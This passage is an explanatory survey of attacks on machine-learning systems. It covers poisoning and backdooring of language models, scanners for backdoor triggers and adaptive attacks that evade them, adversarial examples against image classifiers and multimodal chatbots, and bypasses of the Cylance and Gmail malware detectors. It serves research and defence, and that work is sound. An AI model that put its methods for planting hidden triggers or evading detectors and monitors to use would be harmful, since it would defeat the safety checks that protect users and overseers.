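The best-known suspected attempt to influence language models in practice is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that spread pro-Kremlin claims. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to a copy of a report by the misinformation tracker NewsGuard in the AI Incident Database. The sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a research group, suspected that the articles were really meant for chatbots.

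In that report, published in March 2025, NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. According to The Decoder, the questions covered 15 false stories that the network had spread since 2022. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found much less repetition, using 13 prompts on Kremlin-linked themes put to four chatbots from locations in Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to a Kremlin-linked site. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots mostly refer to such sites when there is little reliable coverage to cite instead. ChatGPT and Copilot also did well in an informal check published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), where both rejected two of the false stories NewsGuard had used and linked to fact-checkers.

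The two figures do not directly contradict each other. NewsGuard chose stories that the network was known to have pushed, so its 33% measures how chatbots handle those stories, not how often an ordinary user would meet them. Both question samples were small, and the chatbots and dates differed.

Neither figure shows that the network poisoned any training data. Many chatbots search the web while they answer, and a false article retrieved this way enters at test time without affecting the model's training. Removing the sites from search results would fix that problem at once, whereas a model that had learned the claims in training would need retraining. The network's material may still reach training sets indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found the network's domains cited in Wikipedia articles and in the notes that X users attach to posts.

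### When clean data makes the poison stronger

In Souly and colleagues' experiments, extra clean data did little to weaken the attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which such data made the attack work. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. They then trained a model on the same 5,000 lists mixed with 100,000 ordinary ones written for other users or for nobody in particular. It answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

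Longer training does not explain the change, because the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. Twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%.

The effect also appeared in a simple classifier of handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on images of the digits 0 to 4, labeled them all as 7, and tested whether the patch would also make the classifier label other digits as 7. With 500 patched images, it did so for 9.8% of the other digits. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%.

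Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small statistical model. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing numbers) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so the training data give no way to tell which of them calls for German. Training favours the more prominent feature, which is the task. The clean lists show the same task without German, and that leaves only the name to explain the difference. They estimate the share L of the behaviour that the trigger will produce as:

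L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is to train the model to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and c is much larger than a. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned lists alone and 76% when 100,000 closely matching clean lists are added, close to the observed 0% and 72%.

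The clean data has to resemble the poisoned data. When general instruction examples replaced the ordinary number lists, the model produced no German at all. Clarke and colleagues also used small models and purpose-built data, and another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the behaviour without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned lists. Even so, someone who tests a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone could miss the poison.

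### Defences and what each assumes

Developers can guard against poisoned data without recognizing it by checking its provenance, meaning where it came from. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page over time to spot new material. For image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, the publisher could store a digital fingerprint of each image, so that a developer would notice if a new owner of the site had swapped it. These measures work only if the trusted sources are trustworthy and the content was clean when first recorded. Checking fingerprints would also exclude images that a site had changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing.

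Filtering depends on a poisoned document looking suspicious on its own. Random gibberish does, but Hu and colleagues' most effective documents were ordinary technical prose, and Clarke and colleagues' lists contained only numbers. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) also showed that data that passes safety screening can still misalign a model. A filter must also catch nearly all the poison, because the attacker needs so few documents. If it removes 90%, an attacker who needs 250 documents can plant 2,500. That may be little extra work for someone with direct access to a dataset, but an attacker posting web comments would have to try about 1.9 million pages instead of 190,000.

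A developer can also search the finished model, rather than its training data, for a trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes work towards a scanner for models with public weights (learned parameters). According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds phrases close to a trigger. For a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, it produced phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of those phrases set off the backdoor, so a person would still have to work out the exact trigger.

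Khilar (2026) looked for triggers by examining a model's weights without running it, in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. In two small models, the method ranked part of the trigger first in the whole vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then tried adaptive attacks, which train the model with a penalty on whatever the detector measures. These pushed the trigger out of first place in the overall ranking but left traces in individual parts of the model. Someone who only posts poisoned web pages could not carry out such an attack, because it requires control of the training, which the supplier in *BadNets* had.

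Trigger search requires access to the model's weights, which customers of a commercial chatbot do not have, and it works best on short fixed phrases. A trigger that matches any file path containing a certain name may be harder to identify.

For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check what the model is about to do. The developer can run the model in an isolated environment, allow only approved commands, or ask a person to confirm risky ones. These checks work even if nobody finds the trigger, but they depend on the harmful action looking harmful. An unexpected download from an unknown website is easier to recognize as harmful than a subtle flaw in code that the user asked the model to write.

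## Small changes to images that make a classifier fail

Unlike a backdoor, evasion does not require the attacker to corrupt a model's training. Even a model trained carefully on clean data gives wrong answers on some inputs, and an attacker can calculate some of these inputs. Researchers have studied them most closely in image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Anyone can check by eye whether an altered picture still shows the same thing.

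Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named such inputs adversarial examples. They treated an image x as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. Given a classifier f and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that produces that label:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

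Here ‖r‖ is the length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squares of its entries. The problem is too hard to solve exactly when the classifier is a neural network, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the classifier's loss on label l, and adjusted the weight until the classifier output l.

The search succeeded on every image and network tested. The changes it found made AlexNet, a well-known network for classifying photographs, label a school bus and other unrelated pictures "ostrich". On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change per pixel value was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

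Small random changes to an image have almost no effect on a classifier. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made images of handwritten digits barely legible, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Calculated changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to 0%.

### How a thousand small changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained the effect of small changes with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results. If an attacker may change each value by at most ε, the most damaging change moves every value by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. With n weights of average size m, the score then shifts by ε·m·n.

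Suppose a classifier has 1,000 weights of size 0.01, some positive and some negative. It outputs "cat" when the score is above zero, and a certain picture scores 0.5. The attacker lowers each pixel value with a positive weight by 0.1 and raises each one with a negative weight by 0.1. Each change lowers the score by only 0.001, but together they lower it by 1.0, from 0.5 to −0.5, and the label changes. If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.03. With 100 weights instead of 1,000, the best attack with changes of this size would shift the score by only 0.1.

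A neural network is not linear, but over a short distance a linear function may approximate it well. The gradient of the loss then plays the part of the weights, because it gives the rate at which the loss rises as each input value rises. This leads to the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ stands for the model's parameters, y is the correct label and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input. The attack takes one gradient calculation. In the best-known example, an ε of 0.007 made a network label a panda as a gibbon. On handwritten digits, an ε of 0.25 gave one network an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change that large is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

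Goodfellow and colleagues also used the method as a defence. They trained a network on an equal mix of ordinary images and newly generated adversarial examples, and its error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size did not help, since random noise seldom comes close to the change that most increases the network's error.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

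A single step works less well when the loss curves between the original image and the edge of the permitted range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a stronger attack, projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
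2. Calculate the gradient of the loss L and move every value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Return any value that has moved more than ε from the original to that limit. This is the projection, written Π.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

They then described training as a contest between this attack and the developer:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all permitted changes δ ]

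For the inner maximum, the attacker finds the change to each image that raises the loss most, and for the outer minimum, the developer chooses parameters that keep the loss low on those changed images. In practice, the developer attacks each batch of training images, updates the model on the attacked versions, and repeats the process on the next batch using the updated model.

If the highest loss that any permitted change could cause were small for every possible image, none of those changes could fool the model. But projected gradient descent only estimates that maximum. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, and for each image it reached nearly the same loss every time. They took this as evidence that attacks using gradients would rarely find a change that caused much higher loss, though it could not rule out rare changes that did.

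Their main test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. Ordinary training gave their network 95.2% accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training reduced that to 87.3%, but the network kept 56.1% accuracy against the one-step attack and 45.8% against 20 steps of projected gradient descent. With changes this large, a network trained only against the one-step attack learned to resist it but stayed defenceless against projected gradient descent.

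### Attacks without access to the model

These attacks need the model's gradients, which only someone with its parameters can calculate. An outsider's main alternatives are to send the model many queries and work out from its outputs where its decisions change, or to build adversarial examples on a different model and hope they also fool the target. Carminati and colleagues' simulated fraudster used the second method, with a stand-in for the bank's detector.

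Szegedy and colleagues found that examples built to fool one classifier often transfer to another. Examples built for one digit classifier fooled a smaller network 20.3% of the time, while random noise about one and a half times as large never did. Some examples also transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the data. Adversarial training makes transfer harder. A network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way kept 64.2% accuracy against examples built on an independently trained copy of itself, and 86.0% against examples built on a copy with ordinary training.

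Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, doubt that gradient attacks matter much in practice. They argue that an attacker who has broken into a system can usually get the same result more easily by tampering with the model or its software. This objection is reasonable for a classifier inside a company's network, but anyone can send an image to a public chatbot without breaking in.

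In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) attacked commercial models that read both images and text. They had no access to the internal workings of these models, so they used several open CLIP models, which convert pictures and phrases into lists of numbers that are similar when the picture and phrase match. Using projected gradient descent, they altered a picture until its numbers resembled those of a target picture or phrase, without changing any pixel value by more than 8/255 of the full range. They then sent the altered picture to the commercial models.

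In one test, they moved eight photographs of famous events, including the Moon landing, towards the phrase "fake news". They asked six models five times whether each photograph was authentic:

| Model | Answers that called the event fake |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% |

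The sample is small and the team chose the photographs by hand, so the percentages are rough. A larger test, using 90 altered portraits of ten celebrities, indicates that it is easier to hide an identity than to replace it with a particular one. Four models failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of cases, but named the person the attacker had chosen in only 22% to 54%.

Pictures with prominent text were harder to disguise because the models could still read the words. For a box of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, the team had to allow changes of up to 32/255. Five of six models then answered that it was safe in pregnancy in all five attempts, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized the drug. Zhang and colleagues also got explicit images past content filters. They point out that training a model to refuse harmful requests does not address these attacks, since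 the model answers honestly but misidentifies the picture. The user sees an ordinary photograph, with no sign that it has been altered.

### Stickers on a stop sign

An attacker who wants to fool a car's camera usually cannot edit the digital image, so the attack has to work after printing and under changing light, distance and angle. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), by Ivan Evtimov, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues, describes an algorithm for finding one pattern that works under many such conditions. For a real stop sign, the pattern was a few black and white stickers.

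The team tested the sign first in the laboratory and then in the field, where they filmed it from a moving vehicle. The classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen, a speed limit, for 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames.

The field test partly answered an earlier claim by Lu and colleagues, recounted in *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), that realistic changes of viewpoint would defeat physical attacks. After the stop-sign results, they raised a different objection in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). A classifier only has to name a sign it is given, while a car needs a detector, which must also find the sign in a full street scene. The standard detectors they tested still recognized the altered signs.

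Neither experiment involved a complete driving system, so neither shows whether a car would have stopped. A car receives many frames of the same sign as it approaches, and may also have a map that marks the junction. In the field test, about one frame in seven did not produce the attackers' label. Whether those frames would be enough to make a car stop depends on how its software combines the readings. An attacker could also cover or remove the sign. Zhang and colleagues note that crude methods like this often work when the change doesn't need to be invisible.

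*Adversarial camera stickers* describes an attack that puts a sticker with small dots on the camera, so the attacker doesn't have to alter every sign. The attacker needs access to the camera but leaves nothing on the road for other people to notice.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

Adversarial training is slow and lowers accuracy, so researchers proposed many faster defences. A common one cleans up the image before classifying it, for example by removing fine detail. If the cleaning step involves rounding, tiny changes to the input usually have no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Projected gradient descent then has no direction to follow and can't find the adversarial examples, even though they still exist.

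Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine came with claims of resistance to an attacker with full access. Seven depended on gradients that were missing, random or unusable, and each problem had a remedy:

- If a step has no useful gradient, the attacker runs the defence normally but calculates the gradient as if a smooth substitute stood in its place. A cleaning step returns nearly the same image it received, so the attacker can often just ignore it in the gradient calculation.
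- If the defence changes the image at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- If the defence passes the image through a very long chain of calculations, the gradient can shrink to nothing or grow out of control. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables to avoid differentiating through the chain.

These attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Accuracy fell to 0% for four, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not hide the gradient, kept 47% accuracy.

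Athalye and colleagues listed some warning signs of a hidden gradient. One is that a one-step attack does better than a many-step attack, which should be stronger. Another is that an attacker who can't see inside the model does better than one with full access. A third is that the attack fails even with no limit on how much of the image can change, when the attacker could replace all of it.

The episode helped make adaptive attacks the required test. Testing with a fixed attack shows only whether a defence stops that attack, but a real attacker can study the defence and adapt. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defences were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020.

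But Tramèr and colleagues then used existing techniques to break all thirteen recent defences they examined, almost all of which had passed their designers' own adaptive tests. Many designers had tested their defence with an attack built for an earlier one, without adapting it. One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero, so that small changes to the input made the output jump. A standard set of attacks reduced one such model's accuracy to 18.5%, and a more persistent attack reduced it to 7.4%. Tramèr and colleagues' tailored attack reduced another model's accuracy to 0.16%.

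The same mistake has recurred since. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that two research groups broke defences that use an image generator to "purify" the input. Earlier tests of these defences had calculated the gradient through the generator incorrectly and sampled its randomness too few times.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each one needs careful fitting. AI agents may be changing that. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures how well language models break published image defences without human help. According to Talluri, the best results were 75% on simplified exercises and 21% on researchers' real code. Those figures date from early 2025 and probably understate what current agents can do.

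### What a certified radius guarantees

Even a careful adaptive test can only fail to find an attack. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a certain size exists. The best-known method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Talluri credits to Cohen and colleagues. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and outputs the most common answer. The noise on each value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The certified radius is then:

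R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the most common class under noise, and p₂ is an upper bound on the probability of the second most common class. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. No change of length ‖r‖ below R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. This is because a small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, which limits how many votes can change.

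With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if an attacker changes them all equally, the guarantee covers changes of up to about 5/255 per value. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the same radius covers an equal change of less than one brightness step (1/255) per value.

The guarantee is only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can also be certified. It does not cover a large sticker or a rotated picture, which change the image by far more than R. The defender must estimate p₁ and p₂ from samples, which takes many runs of the model for each image and leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong. More noise can widen the radius, but it also hides detail that the classifier needs.

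Other certified methods analyze the network's calculations directly. One model certified this way has a proven accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value, but it classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

### The best robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. If researchers have found a stronger attack against a particular model, RobustBench ranks the model by its lower accuracy under that attack. The figures below are from April 2026 and are for an attacker who has full access to the model and may change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

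| Model | Test images | Accuracy on clean images | Best known accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Current leader | CIFAR-10 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Current leader | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 75.22% | 42.66% |

The gap between clean and robust accuracy is therefore 20 points for the best CIFAR-10 model and 33 points for the best CIFAR-100 model. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks the same CIFAR-10 model first.

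The leaderboard needs adaptive attacks because AutoAttack alone can overstate a model's robustness. The runner-up scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack fitted to its defence lowered the figure to 73.10%. Robustness to one kind of change is also a poor predictor of robustness to others. Talluri cites a benchmark of 16 models and nine types of attack in which the models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could pick the most effective type.

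Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) describe the leading model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained it on 300 million synthetic images, using a ten-step attack, so each training step takes about nine times as much computation as normal. They predicted, by extrapolating from smaller models, that robust accuracy would level off near 90% regardless of computing power. In a small study, people also got only about 90% of the attacked images right. Some attacks had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted, so 90% may be a fairer target than 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching 90% with current methods would take 25,000 leading AI chips about 3,000 years.

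Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy when nobody is attacking. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100, and 8.5 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The comparison is approximate because about half the models had no exact counterpart.

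On clean images, the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model is right 99.5% of the time, and the leading robust model makes about twelve times as many mistakes. A company that seldom faces this kind of attack could reasonably decide that the protection is not worth the extra mistakes.

### Why adversarial examples exist

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in small "pockets" among the possible images, too rare for random sampling to find. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) notes that later work undermined this idea by showing that adversarial examples fill dense regions.

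Goodfellow and colleagues attributed these failures to the linearity of neural networks. Their account explains why a single gradient step works so well and why simple linear classifiers are vulnerable too. It also suggests why images altered to fool one model can fool another, since different models trained on the same task would learn similar weights. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption and found that networks are less linear along the attack direction than along random ones. This result counts against the strict form of the explanation more than against the idea that many small effects add up, which can make a network vulnerable even if it is far from linear.

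A third view is that classifiers learn features that do predict the label but that a small change can reverse. For example, a faint texture that people don't notice might be common in photographs of cats, and training only for accuracy would lead a classifier to use it. This would explain transfer between models trained on separate data, because the same textures appear in both sets. It would also explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy, since the model has to stop using some useful information. Bunzel's results fit this view, since only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

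The last explanation is geometric. Suppose data formed a round cloud in 3,072 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and a classifier was wrong only on the 1% of points beyond a flat boundary. A typical point would be about 55 units from the centre of the cloud but only about 2.3 units from the boundary, so moving it by around 4% of its distance from the centre would be enough to cause an error. In this setting, a classifier would need an extremely low error rate to keep typical points far from any mistake. However, real images do not form a round cloud, and people are fooled far less often when looking at the same number of pixels. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues that the weakness is typical of convolutional networks, a standard design for images, which would mean it is not just an accident of particular training runs.

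These explanations are partly compatible. The linear argument depends on the number of dimensions, and a feature that small changes can reverse may have its effect spread thinly over thousands of pixels.

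## Evading a commercial malware detector

In July 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, published a way to get most malicious programs past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that relied on machine learning and was made by BlackBerry's subsidiary Cylance. Traditional antivirus software looks for signatures, patterns taken from known malware, so it can miss a program that nobody has catalogued. Cylance's model instead judged a file by its general characteristics. Skylight added text from a harmless program to the malicious file, without changing the model or the malicious code.

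### How Cylance scored a file

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes the scoring process, which the two researchers worked out by studying a copy of the product:

1. The software takes a program file apart and records its properties, such as its structure, its date and the pieces of text inside it.
2. It converts these properties into 7,000 numbers, called features.
3. A neural network reduces the features to 256 values, then to another 256, and finally to a single score. The score runs from −1,000 for the most malicious files to +1,000 for the most harmless.
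4. A separate mechanism compares the file with a few dozen groups of known programs. If the file is close enough to one of them, the mechanism can override the score.

Ashkenazy and Zini suspected that Cylance had added the last step to correct the model's mistakes. One of the groups was a popular online game. Disguising malware as the game looked hopeless because the comparison used thousands of features, some very hard to change. But they guessed that Cylance had also retrained its main model to accept the game, and that the model had learned to treat the game's text as strong evidence that a file was harmless. They never saw the training, so they couldn't confirm this explanation, but the bias was easy to confirm by scoring files with and without the text.

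Harmless material can outweigh malicious features in a detector's score. As a simplified example, suppose a file has 40 suspicious features that each lower its score by 20 points, for a total of −800. If the attacker adds 900 pieces of text that each raise the score by 2 points, the total becomes +1,000, even though all 40 suspicious features remain. Small contributions can also combine in a neural network, as they do in attacks on images.

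A human analyst would not let text from a game offset signs of malware, since a program that steals passwords is just as dangerous with that text in it. Cylance could have prevented this evasion with a rule that no feature ever counts in a file's favour, but the rule would probably block more legitimate programs, because some of them also do things that look suspicious.

Ashkenazy and Zini only needed to find features that were both influential and easy to change, which they could do without a gradient. Text was an obvious candidate. They also had the model on their own computer, where they could score as many files as they liked without Cylance noticing. Both described themselves as inexperienced in AI. According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the analysis, the bypass and the blog post took them about a week in total.

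The added text raised the score of one well-known hacking tool from −852 to +999. The method also worked on all ten programs in a list of the top malware for May 2019. In a larger test on 384 malicious files from online collections, the most effective version made the detector label 340 (88.54%) as harmless.

### The company's fix and the vulnerability note

Skylight published its findings on 18 July without telling BlackBerry first. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that Skylight had not considered the bypass a software vulnerability. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Skylight did withhold the name of the game at first to give Cylance time to fix the problem.

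BlackBerry (2019) replied on 21 July in a post titled *Resolution for BlackBerry Cylance Bypass*. It confirmed the problem but disputed Skylight's description of it as a "universal bypass", because the technique defeated only one anti-malware component, and only in certain circumstances. The product's other components included memory monitoring and script control. But Skylight had run modified hacking tools on virtual machines protected by Cylance, and the product had not stopped them.

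To fix the flaw, BlackBerry added tampering checks to the software that extracts features, trained the model to detect when certain features had too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It changed its cloud scoring service first and promised to update customers' computers within days.

On 1 August 2019 the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, issued vulnerability note VU#489481, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass*. The note gives a reported success rate of about 85% for the bypass, and Cylance's own figure of 50% from internal tests. The centre does not explain the difference, but concludes that an attacker would need little effort either way. Even at 50%, an attacker with a copy of the product could test several malicious programs in private and send only those that passed.

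The centre expected the patch to stop the specific text Skylight used and to make similar tricks harder to find. It did not expect an easy solution to the wider problem, and thought the remaining features would "almost certainly" leave enough room for tampering. It based this prediction on attacks against image and face recognition, but acknowledged it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would make such attacks harder. The centre advised customers to add other layers of detection, such as scanning at the mail server, and advised developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning. The next day, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, directed users to the note in its alert *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019).

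Cylance told the centre that it had fully fixed the flaw. In an update on 7 September, Skylight reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Skylight could not check the company edition, which Cylance said was fixed.

### Why the file must still run

An altered image usually has to look unchanged to people, but altered malware has to keep working. For a detector f and a malicious program x, the attacker looks for a new file x′ such that:

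f(x′) = "harmless", and x′ does the same harm as x

The formula has no bound ε on the size of the change, because no one compares the two files by eye. The attacker can add any amount of material, so a certified radius, which covers only changes up to a fixed size, is of little use.

Programs are in one way harder to alter than pictures, because changing one byte in the wrong place can stop a program from running, while a picture with one changed pixel is still recognizable. Following a gradient may also lead to a combination of features that no working program could have. The attacker therefore needs to know which parts of a file can change without affecting what it does, which takes more knowledge of file formats than of machine learning.

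An attacker who has this knowledge can still use gradients. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked part of Gmail's malware scanning with Google's permission. Gmail cannot run its most thorough scanners on every attachment, so a small neural network called Magika helps identify each file's type and send it to the right scanner. If Magika misidentifies a PDF, the file may never reach the PDF scanner.

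Google had published Magika, and Gmail used the same parameters as the public version, so the researchers could calculate gradients exactly. Magika also read only 1,536 bytes of each file, whatever its length. Changing five bytes made Magika misclassify a file 90% of the time if the file didn't have to keep working. Reaching the same success rate while keeping files of seven common types working took 13 bytes.

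That 90% is how often Magika misidentified the file, not the share of malware that reached an inbox. The team tested the whole system with one malicious PDF, which they chose because popular antivirus scanners did not already detect it. They also had to get around simpler checks on the file's name and format. Gmail then delivered the file to a second account the team controlled.

Nasr and colleagues next looked for a defence that would work if Google kept the production model's parameters secret. Retraining the same design from a different random start reduced the success rate of a ten-byte attack from about 90% to 35%, but an attacker could regain much of that difference by training several substitute models. Even an attacker with a lot of computing power had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time against the defence that Google eventually deployed. The team aimed only to make Magika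 hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of the system.

### How attackers evade phishing detectors

Skylight and the Google team were researchers, so their results show what an attacker could do. To look for evidence of what attackers actually do, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues obtained records from a security company for their paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022). The company's detector uses image classifiers to recognize phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords.

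In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain, for human analysts to check. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The rest were unlike anything in the detector's training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

The 100 pages used simple tricks. The attackers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, and used cropping on 20. Some pages combined several tricks, and others left out the logo or misspelled words such as "password". Phishers have used some of these methods for decades to stop software from reading text in images. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that gradient calculations were unlikely to have produced any of the pages, but they could not rule it out, because a blurred logo looks much the same whether the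 attacker guessed or calculated.

The sample is also limited to pages that left the detector uncertain. A very successful attack would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would not have reached the analysts. The study is therefore good evidence that simple evasion happens and partly works, but weaker evidence that sophisticated evasion does not happen.

Two contests suggest why attackers might not bother with gradients. In a 2021 contest, entrants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors. Entrants could see only the detectors' scores. Four teams succeeded on every page with every detector:

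| Final rank | Queries to the detectors | Day of last submission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 42 |
| 2 | 343 | 41 |
| 3 | 608 | 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | 42 |

The contest ranked these teams by number of queries, which researchers often use to measure how much effort an attack takes. The third-placed entrant used almost twice as many queries as the winners, but worked alone and finished a month earlier, using knowledge of how web pages work. The fourth team's queries were probably automated and may have taken little human effort.

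In a malware contest the year before, the best defence stopped 77% of the altered programs that entrants submitted. The winning attackers still got all 50 of their programs past every detector, using a simple technique that was already well known.

### Why a company may not prioritize gradient attacks

A deployed detector is usually one part of a larger system. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook fights spam in four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour, such as posting very fast. Only the last examines the content of the post, using the kind of classifier that researchers usually attack. A spammer has to get past all four layers, and one who fails typically can't tell which layer stopped them. The first layer also blocks the rapid, repeated queries that attackers often need when they target models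 they can't inspect.

Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in a 2022 discussion reproduced by Apruzzese and colleagues that there was little economic reason to prioritize this attack, because many common ones already get past detection. He also bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if criminals used them on a large scale. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that he was describing mass attacks, while researchers often imagine a careful attacker with few targets. Such an attacker might need to succeed only once, before anyone has a sample to study. Attacks may also take less effort than they did in 2022, because AI agents can now do much of the programming.

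### The record in 2025 and 2026

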